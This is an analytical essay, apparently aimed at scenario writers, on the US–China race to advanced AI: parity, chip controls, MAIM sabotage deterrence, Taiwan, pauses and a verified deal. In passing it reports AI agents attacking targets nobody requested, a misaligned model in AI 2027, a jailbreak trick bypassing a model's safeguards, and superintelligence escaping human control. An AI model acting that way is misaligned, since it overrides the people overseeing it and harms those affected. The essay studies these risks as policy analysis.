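An AI tie may also be less stable than a nuclear one. The programme treats a seven-month gap as essentially parity. That is reasonable at today's pace, but if research ran 25 times as fast, seven months would contain almost 15 years of progress. For the tie to be stable, both governments would also have to know they were level. CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders noticing, so each country could wrongly believe it was ahead.

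Both arguments can be right, because one is about the danger without an agreement and the other is about the chance of getting one. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% in an unregulated tie and 15% with an unregulated wide lead, and that an agreement would cut the risk to 5% in either case. If a wide lead had no chance of producing an agreement, a tie would be safer only if its chance of producing one were above 60%. If a wide lead had a 25% chance, the tie would need a chance above 70%.

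Those percentages are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about whether the leader would slow down. The case for parity gets stronger the less people trust the leader to do so. If a leader with plenty of time wasted most of it, the risk with a wide lead might be 25% rather than 15%. A tie would then need only a 20% chance of an agreement to be safer than a wide lead that never produced one.

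Governments' beliefs about coming second also matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race based on that belief as a serious danger to the United States, and proposes a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. A writer could test this idea by running the same evenly matched race twice, with both governments confident in one version that they could survive coming second.

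### Starting takeoff later

The simplest way to put China ahead in a scenario is to delay takeoff into the 2030s. In "Why America Wins", the AI Futures Project expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to nearly zero by 2030 if the United States keeps enforcing its chip controls badly. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead until 2035 or beyond. The group thinks a few hundred million dollars for enforcement could determine which happens.

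If China were three to six months behind the United States at the end of 2027, it would need to advance only 8–17% faster to draw level three years later. At that pace, it would be two to four months ahead by the end of 2032. A takeoff in 2028 would therefore start with the United States ahead, but one in 2032 would start with China ahead, even if neither country had changed its policies.

The last part of that extrapolation may not hold, because Chinese companies would have to do more of their own research as they caught up, and they could not take the lead by copying.

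Newer figures for compute suggest the forecast is a little early. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of compute, measured in gigawatts, rises to 15% by 2031. America would still have slightly less than 70%, more than four times as much. Despite that gap, China could be level by then if it put most of its compute into one project while American companies stayed separate.

### Building chips at home

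*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by the LessWrong writer romeo (2025), gives a more detailed scenario. In it, Chinese leaders realise in late 2026 how far behind their chips are and triple their subsidies to the industry, to about $120 billion a year. Two separate teams work on lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. Each has around 10,000 employees and spends more than $10 billion a year. ASML, by comparison, spent about $30 billion on research in total between 2000 and 2024.

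The Chinese teams advance twice as fast as ASML once did because they can take apart its older machines, hire its former staff and steal some of its secrets. They can mass-produce machines for making 2020-quality chips by the end of 2027, and EUV machines a few years later. The author now sees about a 30% chance that China moves at least this fast, down from 50%.

In the story, China gets ahead through quantity while still trailing in quality. It is about 13 years behind ASML in late 2027, and at twice ASML's historical pace it would still be about nine years behind in late 2031. Around 2029, China has five times America's energy, talent and robots but only a fifth of America's capital and compute. The robots then help it build chip factories faster than the United States can.

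### Loosening the controls

China could also get more American chips. Anthropic's gloomy scenario and OpenAI's Global AI with Chinese Characteristics both include looser export controls. When CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) came out in early September, the US government still had major decisions to make about China's access to chips. The November rule on rentals then tightened that access.

A few extra chip shipments would not put China ahead. Even if it combined 90% of its compute, it would need roughly two to four million more H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to match an American company with 10–15% of the world's supply. That is two to five times the number of chips Washington has approved. The purchases also need Beijing's consent, and Beijing has delayed some of them.

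### Using AI faster

China might gain an advantage over America without having the best models. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) describes China as focusing on scale, speed and everyday use while America pursues breakthroughs. Open models help because companies can deploy them cheaply in factories, logistics networks and robots, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). They also appeal to poorer countries. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that Chinese models already have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

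Whether this amounts to a lead depends on how far AI advances. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead at the frontier could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence, but that adoption deserves priority if AI is impressive but hits limits. In the second case, China could become the stronger power with little risk of extinction from runaway AI, because no one would have built a system capable of escaping human control.

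Wider adoption can also produce a lead at the frontier if research runs short of data. In romeo's story, a company with 100 times as many users collects 100 times as much feedback for training its next model. By 2032 in the story, the best systems learn continually from use, and China's wider deployment helps it take a narrow lead.

### Who rules and who survives

That story splits in 2032, when AI becomes better than any human programmer. In one branch, a new kind of algorithm produces superintelligence within a few months. America is ahead but loses control, and the AI keeps people on Earth out of fondness for about a century before pushing them out. In the other, superintelligence is about 18 months away. China builds it first, keeps control of it and wins a war with the United States. China then takes 95% of the galaxies but lets other countries keep their land.

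| | America leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | People lose control | Not written |
| **Slow takeoff** | Not written | China keeps control |

The author rightly warns against concluding that a Chinese lead is safer, and attributes the difference to factors that accompany takeoff speed. Filling the two empty cells would test that explanation. If speed is what matters, China should also lose control in a fast takeoff, and America should have a better chance in a slow one.

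A permanent dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived. The 2032 story acknowledges that a China with superintelligence could behave much worse, but so could an American president or company with sole control of it.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year. A DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are better evidence about misuse than about loss of control, since a model can refuse every malicious request and still have goals of its own. They also don't show how a Chinese project would behave with a long lead, when it could devote more resources to safety.

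RAND's scenarios are broader. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) varies who gains from AGI and how concentrated its development is.

| Result | Many developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
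| Neither gains | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

China gains in both scenarios in the second row. It is the sole leader in Authoritarian Advantage. Cold War 2 has several developers and strengthens America's rivals, particularly China, according to RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). Pavel and colleagues tested the scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so China gaining in two of the eight doesn't imply a one-in-four chance that it will gain.

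The table has no row for extinction. Neither country would be better off if an AI killed everyone, but the same is true if small groups became more powerful than governments. A writer who cares about survival should therefore ask, in addition to RAND's two questions, whether anyone still controls the AI.

### Why few stories put China first

Detailed accounts of a Chinese lead seem rare. The 2032 story is one of the fuller ones, but its author wrote it in three days and calls the endings weak. OpenAI gives each of its Chinese-led futures a sentence, and RAND's Authoritarian Advantage takes about a page. CNAS considers a period in which only one country has AGI. It advises Washington on what to do if that country is China, but analyses choices rather than telling a story. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress instead of by who leads.

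Chips are probably the main reason so few scenarios put China in the lead. Many of the best-known ones have takeoff in 2027 or 2028, when a Chinese lead is hard to explain. Most of the writers are also American or British and want to influence their own governments, and warning of a Chinese victory may do that better than writing a scenario around one. They also know less about how Beijing makes decisions, and players in tabletop games were similarly less comfortable in Chinese roles.

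A useful branch that needs little new research would swap the countries in *AI 2027*'s vote. Officials in Beijing would have evidence that their best model is misaligned, with America two months behind. Beijing could stop its single project with one order, but to stop the Americans too, it would have to persuade Washington to restrain several competing companies, each of which had just seen a chance to take the lead.

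## Adding sabotage and war

In most of the branches so far, the trailing country keeps working, steals a model or asks for a deal. It could also attack the leader's project. A government that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to attack while it still can.

Whether a government attacks depends on what it believes about the race. Suppose Beijing sees an 80% chance that the United States will soon be able to dominate it. It thinks a strike on American data centres would cut that chance to 30% but bring a 40% risk of major war. If it considers war and domination equally bad, waiting means an 80% chance of disaster and striking means at most 70%, so it strikes. If it had put the chance of domination at only 30%, it would wait, because the 40% risk of war from striking is already higher than that.

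Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through takeoff. Runners-up sometimes attacked in the game Intelligence Rising, and its developers have grown more worried about this over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

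### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments could turn this fear into a form of deterrence, with states threatening to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect something like it to arise by default and want governments to make it more stable.

A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, starting with spying and covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities, including against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. To make an accidental war less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which projects would provoke them, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

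Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles can expect to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country attacks its rival's AI project before the rival has finished it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think many critics wrongly hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI sabotage has any of them.

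| Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual, with no obvious trigger | Fully automated AI research can be one |
| Both sides can see missiles coming | A state could hide a project or misjudge a rival's | Inspections would help |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | Anonymous sabotage deters too |
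| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Unclear | MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Owners can rebuild or move data centres | Protecting a project takes time and slows it down |
| Losing control of the weapons is unlikely | AI might escape human control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think this way yet | Nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

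The replies about attribution and retaliation are convincing, since sabotage damages a project whoever carries it out. Rivals must still be able to see the project and damage it, and they must know what would provoke sabotage.

### Seeing the project

Chips and data centres are fairly easy to observe, but progress also depends on algorithms and data. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed so little compute. According to the article, China will probably find monitoring easier than the United States will, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate.

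A government could miss a real bid for dominance or see one that isn't there. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake the stockpile for a bid. Suppose one in ten large projects is a real bid, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag nine real bids and 18 harmless projects, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

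Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a violation it can't detect. It could threaten something else, such as non-AI targets, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that the danger exists without MAIM, but a scenario in which deterrence holds still needs an explanation of how each side monitors the other.

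Better security against theft also makes a project harder for rivals to monitor. In *AI 2027*, China loses its last spy in OpenBrain shortly before the company finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. The loss protects the American lead but leaves Beijing without inside information at an especially dangerous time.

### Doing enough damage

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects easy targets. The largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

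MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but never stopped either. A country two months behind could catch up by delaying its rival by two months, but it would then have to expect sabotage in return.

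Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A country that halts its project loses it, and so does a country whose project gets sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to succeed. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the project, V the value of completing it, and H the harm from the attack beyond the loss of the project. Continuing is better than halting if

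(1 − p)V > pH

If H is zero, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, H has to be at least a quarter of V to deter the country, and if it works half the time, H has to be as large as V. Deterring a government that expects to dominate the world therefore takes a threat of something like general war. MIRI also concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would put a lower value on V and be easier to deter.

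Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even against a government determined to race. It would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and hiding its AI progress, which is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want.

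### Knowing where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when a rival could still react. The line is also hard to place, because AI takes over research gradually, and each step may look too minor to justify an attack.

Supporters reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the US might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not defined what would count as sufficiently destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Early acts of sabotage could also show the other side where the line is.

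One weakness of the comparison with the power grid is that taking down a country's electricity is a deliberate act, while a company could cross a line in AI just by trying to build a better programming assistant. A model that is better at programming will often be better at AI research too, and its developers can't predict by how much. A vague threat is less effective at deterring a step that the other side might take without noticing.

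MIRI's alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at chip production or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Chips are easier to count, but limiting them would also delay useful AI.

### If the first to finish wins

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a large enough first-mover advantage destroys deterrence. If the winner takes everything, each country will want to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. Both may race even if they see a high chance of extinction, because they would share the extinction but only one would get the prize.

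This assumes that the leader can finish before anybody stops it. Otherwise, the same prize gives the follower a reason to attack, and the leader may never collect it. Deterrence can therefore survive a large first-mover advantage only if

time to notice + time to decide and act < time from the red line to dominance

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs about three months to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI that is vastly better. A rival that took one month to notice and another to respond could still attack in time, but not if the same progress took three weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections for this stage range from months to years.

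A short window also makes early attacks more tempting. The observability article describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked once it looks close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack before then. Modellers can avoid this spiral by assuming a slower takeoff, but if takeoff is slow enough, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and the follower would then have no reason to attack.

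Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks less useful. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a more resilient AI industry. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Protecting data centres would make a government less afraid of a surprise attack, but it would also make it harder for rivals to stop a project that really was dangerous.

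### How likely sabotage is

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives each a probability. It estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. The chance that the United States would then back down is also 60%.

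Multiplying these gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict. The same numbers imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause a long delay, and a 17% chance that such attacks happen and Washington refuses to back down. A writer who includes sabotage should therefore consider both endings. The probabilities also depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

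Russia might also be the attacker. Delaney thinks it has more reason than China to sabotage the leader because it has no competitive project of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country in this position might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models.

### MIRI's sabotage scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries keep AI weak because each fears what the others would do if it went further. The team rates the dangers of each scenario as follows:

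| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team rates the risk of war as the same under sabotage as under a US national project, but the risk of loss of control as lower, because threats slow development. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, and they are unsure how stable the sabotage scenario would be.

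A project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. Sabotage might stop working as each side learned to block the other's methods. Once AI can do AI research, a country could break out with relatively few chips, so governments might have to delete their best models and somehow prove they had done so.

Threats between countries may not prevent a disaster. If the United States and China credibly promised not to dominate each other, their companies could still rush to superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. A writer who adds sabotage to a scenario therefore still has to specify how well people can align AI.

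### When the leader uses force

The leader can also use sabotage to get more time for safety work. *AI 2040* recommends a deal with China as its Plan A. In its less favoured Plan B, the United States slows China by force.

The time the United States could gain by using force depends on its lead. If it pauses while China keeps working at a reduced speed, the pause can last as long as the lead divided by the fraction of China's speed that remains. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by 40%. With that slowdown, a two-month lead would allow a pause of 3.3 months. To pause for a year with the same lead, the United States would have to slow China by 83%, which probably means destroying data centres. With a seven-month lead, slowing China by 42% would be enough.

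A deal that both sides kept would allow the same pause without attacks. Under Plan B, the United States would have to keep sabotaging China for the whole year while China tried to repair the damage and perhaps retaliate. American companies would also have to pause, or the slowdown would only widen their lead. Force is more useful as a fallback if Beijing refuses every deal, but the attacks could make it refuse.

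### Taiwan

China might also try to close the gap by cutting off Taiwan, where, in *AI 2027*, TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. A war there would reduce the US supply of new chips far more than China's, because China already makes many of its own. But it would not affect the chips already running.

The table shows the estimated effect, in H100-equivalents, of a blockade lasting throughout 2027. The estimates assume that the world's chip stock would otherwise grow 2.2-fold from 45 million, with 72% in the United States, and that a fifth of new American chips come from elsewhere. They also assume that China keeps Huawei's output but loses smuggled chips. The table leaves out licensed imports and chips rented abroad.

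| | End of 2026 | End of 2027, normal trade | End of 2027, blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 million | 71 million | 40 million |
| China | 3.3 million | 4.7 million | 4.2 million |
| American advantage | 10 times | 15 times | 10 times |

In the first year, a blockade would stop the American advantage from growing but would not reduce it much. A longer blockade could matter far more. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, the company makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while the United States would get only about 8 million a year if chip factories outside Taiwan did not expand. Those factories would almost certainly expand, but new ones take years to build.

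China could lift a blockade within days if the two sides reached a deal. An invasion might destroy the factories, and then neither country could get chips from them for years. Even if China captured them intact, it would need spare parts and materials from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States to keep them running.

A short timeline is one reason to leave Taiwan out of a scenario, since the chips already installed are enough for a takeoff that lasts only months. War would also make the story depend on ships, missiles and alliances, which writers on AI may know little about, and Beijing might invade for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI 2027* has both countries move forces around Taiwan but stops short of war. Leaving out war is defensible in a single story but risky across a whole set of branches, because players seized the island's chip factories in about a third of recent Intelligence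 Rising games.

Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. A branch with a five-year takeoff should probably include at least a blockade of the island.

### Defeat, war and loss of control together

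Rendall and colleagues argue that people who want the United States to race should consider three risks together: China could win, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of whatever system comes first. These risks are connected because fear of defeat leads governments to accept more danger from their own AI and a higher risk of war. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" similarly implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war.

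Rendall and colleagues apply this to Aschenbrenner's plan for a healthy American lead, which seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

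Some invented numbers show how the risks combine. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of causing a major war before anyone finishes. If there is no war, the first superintelligence has a 20% chance of escaping control. If it doesn't escape, there is a 50% chance that the United States built it. The chance of a safe American victory is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Even if the United States were certain to beat China, the chance would be only 72%.

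Now suppose the United States races harder, which raises its chance of finishing first to 70% but doubles the other two risks. The chance of a safe American victory falls slightly, to 34%. For someone who cares mainly about human survival and would accept a safe victory by either country, the chance of a good result falls from 72% to 48%.

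## Adding pauses and agreements

A government that fears the dangers of racing can slow down, alone or with China. *AI 2040* sorts possible US responses into five plans. In Plan A, the United States agrees with China to approach superintelligence slowly. In Plan B, it slows China by force, and in Plan C, it slows down alone. Plan D is what happens if it makes no serious effort, and in Plan S, development stops.

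### Spending the lead

Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead for safety work and returns to full speed before China overtakes it. A seven-month lead therefore allows a pause of seven months at most, and a cautious government would end the pause sooner because it wouldn't know exactly how long its lead was.

Whether that is enough depends on how long alignment takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, Plan C can reduce the risk but not remove it.

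The US lead may last longer than its length in months suggests, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The longer figure builds on an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. Copying American models' answers closes about half of that gap.

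Suppose copying always recovers half of the underlying gap. A six-month American pause would then cut that gap from 13 months to seven, and the visible lead from 6.5 months to 3.5. China would catch up fully if the pause lasted 13 months. If copying always recovers 6.5 months, the same six-month pause would cut the visible lead to two weeks. The first assumption seems more realistic, since a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

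The compute figures also suggest that a partial slowdown would have a fairly small effect on the American lead. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their research compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead. Lifland prefers caps on research compute to rules that block a model once it reaches a certain level of ability.

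Both calculations describe today's race. During takeoff, China's own models would speed up its research, so it could close a seven-month gap in less than seven months. A theft just before the pause would shrink the US lead further.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

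He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

In his second, more concrete essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60–90 days, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. But he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

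The timelines in the two essays are hard to reconcile. Amodei would like an extra year or two, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that this lead limits how much democracies can slow down, and that he hopes tighter chip controls will widen it over the next three to five years. That could be too late if the dangerous systems arrive sooner.

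Lifland mainly objects that the November essay has little about China and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown would be enough. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if negotiations failed, moving as slowly as possible without losing to China while also slowing China down.

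In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would rather extend the lead, because that gives the United States more time, and more leverage in talks. The two approaches conflict if negotiations are slow. The first nuclear arms-limitation talks between Washington and Moscow took two and a half years. If the United States paused for that long, it would probably have no lead left to bargain with. But if it kept racing, Beijing would have less reason to believe that the United States wanted a deal.

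In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause only because of China or also thinks a worldwide pause would be a mistake.

### How much time the measures buy

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues, and the training run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

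A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The other figures in the table are Lifland's medians for waiting periods that stay in force throughout takeoff.

| Wait before a new model can help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
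|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90 days) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays add up slowly from one generation of models to the next, because researchers keep using the last model that has finished its waiting period, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days in the first row and 2.1 days in the second. At the second rate, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months, or longer if the delay gained per day of waiting kept falling.

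A 60-day wait would therefore use up about four months of the US lead. A lead of 6–12 months could absorb that, but the United States would still be well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

Somebody also has to check that companies wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But if outsiders in the US can't check the dates, neither can the Chinese government. Embedded evaluators would help in the US, but China would have to trust them too.

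### Plan A, step by step

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, when superintelligence is about a year away. They carry it out imperfectly and "only in the nick of time". Frontier development stops for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*, and then continues under limits that both governments can check.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so governments that know where the chips are and how they are being used can detect most attempts to break the deal's limits. The deal also makes all AI research public, which lets inspectors see what each company is trying and helps dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

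No company has much of a lead after that, so none gains much by rushing. The companies improve their systems gradually, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year.

The United States and China also each keep the ability to destroy the other's compute. If one of them seized its companies' data centres and began to race, the other could destroy the chips before the project finished. This resembles MAIM, but under Plan A the vulnerability is part of an agreement, and open research makes it much easier to see what a rival is building. The threat deters a government from openly breaking the deal, but it doesn't address secret data centres.

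### What a hidden project would need

A covert project would have far fewer chips than the public ones, but it would not have to obey the speed limit. In the scenario, the deal extends the leader's time to superintelligence from about one year to 11. A covert project would therefore finish first if it worked at more than an eleventh of the leader's unrestricted speed.

The table shows estimates of how long a covert project that started in 2029 would take. They use the earlier rule of thumb that research speed rises with compute to the power of 0.53 and with talent to the power of 0.47.

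| Covert project's compute, compared with an unrestricted leader's | Time needed with as many good researchers as the leader | Time needed with a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 years | 7 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 11.5 years | 34 years |

With enough researchers, the cheat could finish by 2040 using slightly more than 1% of the leader's compute. If the world's chip stock kept growing 2.2-fold a year from 45 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, it would reach about 220 million by the start of 2029. An unrestricted leader with 15–20% of that would have 33–44 million, so the cheat would need roughly 400,000.

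That is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If China had 8% of the world's stock in 2029, that number would be only about 2% of the country's chips, and inspectors would have to account for the other 98%. But with a tenth as many researchers, the cheat would need about three million chips, or 18% of China's total, which would be much harder to hide.

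Researchers may therefore be as useful to watch as chips, and open research makes it easier to notice when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and guessed that America was working on an atomic bomb. If a few hundred leading AI researchers stopped publishing, their silence would be at least as noticeable. Watching researchers will become less useful as AI learns to do the research, because a covert project could then run copies of a model instead of hiring people.

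The rule of thumb comes from much smaller differences in compute, so the exact years are unreliable. It also leaves out the possibility that the public projects' AI would help inspectors find the covert project. But it shows that the stricter the speed limit, the smaller a covert project can be and still be dangerous.

Foreign officials told Buckley and Barnes (*China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*) that a team in China's Ministry of State Security helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. Under Plan A, Beijing would have to declare chips that it has spent years concealing. An early, voluntary count of smuggled chips, with no penalty attached, would be a good test of whether it meant to comply.

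### Objections to the deal

Plan A gives up the American lead, since dozens of companies catch up. If the deal collapsed in 2033, China would know everything the United States knew. The AI Futures Project argues that the lead is less valuable than it looks, because it is short and whoever holds it will probably not use it to improve safety. The United States would also still have most of the chips. If those chips had given it a 13-month lead before the deal, it could use them to rebuild some of that lead afterwards, though not immediately.

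This reply is most persuasive to people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China. Someone who thinks alignment will take a few months believes a safe victory is achievable, and will not want to give that up for 11 years of inspections.

The deal might also reward cheating. In an ordinary race, a project with 5% of the leader's compute has almost no chance. Once its rivals have promised to take 11 years, the same project could finish in 2034. A government might sign mainly to slow the other side down. It could gain a similar advantage without hiding any chips, by secretly sabotaging the other country's legal companies while its own carried on.

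Open research reduces what a cheat could gain, because everyone else would be close behind, but it also gives the cheat access to the world's best methods. On balance, Plan A needs inspectors who can catch a medium-sized covert project within about five years, and a government willing to act on what they find.

Another difficulty is who decides when AI companies may take the next step. Suppose American inspectors consider a new model safe and Chinese inspectors don't. If the limits stay in place until both governments agree to lift them, the more cautious one has a veto, which it could use to protect its own industry. If the limits expire unless both renew them, the more impatient government can end them by refusing. Public research would give both governments the same evidence, but they could still disagree, as the committee in AI 2027 did when it split 6–4 despite having shared evidence.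 Without a procedure for settling disagreements, the only remaining pressure is the threat to destroy data centres, which is far too extreme for a dispute over test results.

The politics may be the weakest part of the plan, which Semafor compares to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest. The reader who quoted the footnote objects that the plan assumes American leaders will share the safety movement's view of AI by about 2028. If they did, the reader adds, they would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave such a dangerous technology in private hands. That would change the deal considerably, because the two governments would own the projects they were supposed to restrain.

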